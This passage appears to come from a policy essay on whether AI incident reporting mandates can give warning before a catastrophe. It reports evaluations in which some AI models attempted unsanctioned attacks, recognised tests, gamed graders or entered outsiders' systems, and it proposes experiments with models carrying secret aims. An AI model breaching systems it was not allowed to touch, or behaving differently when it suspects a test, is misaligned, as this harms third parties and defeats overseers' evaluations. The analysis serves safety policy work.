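| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because something prevented it from trying. Someone who had seen only its perfect score of 0% would have been surprised by the rates of 7% and 32% for the two later OpenAI models. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model's reasoning described the results it was receiving as fabricated.

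Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the exercise as a test of their behaviour much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. The early results might look like this if Bostrom's story were true, but they would also look like this if Anthropic had fixed the problem and its models had independently become better at spotting tests.

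The models seem to have been trying to finish the task they had been given, and nothing here suggests that they were waiting for a better chance to act. They often set out their plans in reasoning that the researchers could read. The incidents therefore support the view that weaker systems fail visibly, at least when they fail in this way. They are much weaker evidence about systems with secret long-term aims, because seeing one kind of failure doesn't rule out another.

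The case also shows how little a warning can achieve. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's testing incidents began in different ways but all involved a failure to monitor the tests. An authority could usefully warn about that failure, but four days would have been very little time to act on the warning.

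In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgment, but it carries more weight because he had earlier argued that people could learn from weaker systems. His forecast doesn't rule out precursors, since developers can already see models gaming their tests, but it suggests that there may be little time to use them. California, for example, would publish only three annual summaries in that time.

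### What a silent year would mean

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is safe, a 30% chance that it is dangerous and gives warning, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and gives none. If it is dangerous and gives warning, she expects an average of two incident reports a year. Otherwise she expects none. All these figures are invented.

If the reports arrive independently of one another, the chance of a year without any is *e*⁻², or about 13.5%, in the second case. A silent year is certain in the other two. By Bayes' rule, her new probability for each case is its starting probability multiplied by its chance of silence, divided by the sum of these products for all three cases, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.135 + 0.2 = 0.741.

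| | Before | After one silent year | After two silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Dangerous, with warning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous, without warning | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

After the first silent year, the total chance of danger falls from 50% to about 32%. But the chance of danger without warning rises from 20% to 27%, and it now makes up five-sixths of the danger that remains. More silent years lower the total only slightly, because it can never fall below 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

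She should still prefer the stronger rule after the silent year. With the payoffs from the first worked example, it beats the reporting mandate by 14.5 points before that year and by 12.6 points after it. The case for the stronger rule weakens only slightly because the silent year mostly lowered her estimate of the dangers that reports could have helped with anyway.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous events are reported to the authorities. If companies reported only half of them, she would expect one report a year instead of two, and a year without reports would lower the total danger only to 38%. If the legal definition excluded all of them, she would learn nothing from a lack of reports, and the total would stay at 50%. The narrow state definition could make California's first summary almost as uninformative.

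A lack of reported incidents can also mean that nobody looked in the right place. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into outsiders' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. The company found that case in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first that no comparable cases were missed, because it covered far more records and found the four cases Anthropic already knew about.

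### From a precursor to a prevented catastrophe

Even when a precursor exists, several more things have to go right. In another invented example, there is a 60% chance that a catastrophe has a precursor, a 50% chance that somebody reports it, a 40% chance that somebody acts on the report, and a 50% chance that the fix works. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The share of catastrophes averted is then

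0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6%. Perfect reporting would double this to 12%, but acting on every report would raise it to 15%. At Davis-Besse, the precursor existed and the plant reported it, and the chain broke at the third step. If reporting, action and repair all worked perfectly, 40% of catastrophes would still happen, because they had no precursor.

A mandate should also be credited only with the reports that companies wouldn't have made voluntarily. If they would have reported 30% of precursors without a law, 3.6% of catastrophes would have been averted anyway, and the mandate adds 2.4 percentage points. That may still be worth the money. At the high estimate of $7 million a year used earlier, the mandate would break even if there were a 0.3% chance each year of a catastrophe that cost $100 billion. Someone who thinks the risk is at least that high should therefore want the mandate,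 but should also be alarmed that about 94% of catastrophes would still happen.

### What reporting is worth without precursors

A reporting system can still help after a catastrophe has begun, if the catastrophe takes hours or days to unfold. When AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, the institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Few organisations could do that without practice. Officials who handle minor incidents learn whom to call at each laboratory, which systems can be shut down and what evidence to save. Ortega would have an agency coordinate emergency containment and developers notify it within 24 hours.

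The state laws create the contacts but don't require drills, and officials who receive hardly any reports will get little practice. Simulated emergencies would train them whether or not real incidents occurred. None of this would help if an AI system did its damage in minutes or had already made sure nobody could switch it off.

If catastrophic failures come without warning, disclosing capabilities is more useful than reporting incidents, because a model can be dangerously capable without ever having misbehaved. A legislature could limit what developers do with a model once it reaches a certain level of capability, without waiting for an accident. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use could give officials some of the evidence they would need.

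### Evidence that would change the odds

For each serious AI incident from now on, investigators could search the developer's records from the previous year for an earlier event with the same cause. To avoid hindsight bias, someone unaware of the later incident should judge whether the earlier event had looked important at the time. If most serious incidents had a recognisable precursor, the 60% in the example would be about right or too low. If investigators with full access rarely found one, reporting would be much less useful.

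Researchers could test the argument about hidden aims more directly. One team would train increasingly capable models, kept in containment, to have a secret aim, and would mix them with ordinary models. A second team would try to identify the altered models using only the kind of information that incident reports contain. If the second team caught the weaker models but not the stronger ones, Bostrom's worry would look much more serious. The result would be limited, because a deliberately planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

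AISI could also repeat its replays in settings realistic enough that models seldom recognise them as tests. It would then need to compare the newer Anthropic models with Mythos 5 only in runs where neither showed signs of recognising the test. If the newer models still almost never attacked, and monitors found equally few attempts in ordinary use, that would be good evidence of real improvement. If their attack rate rose towards 60%, the apparent improvement would have been mostly due to being tested.
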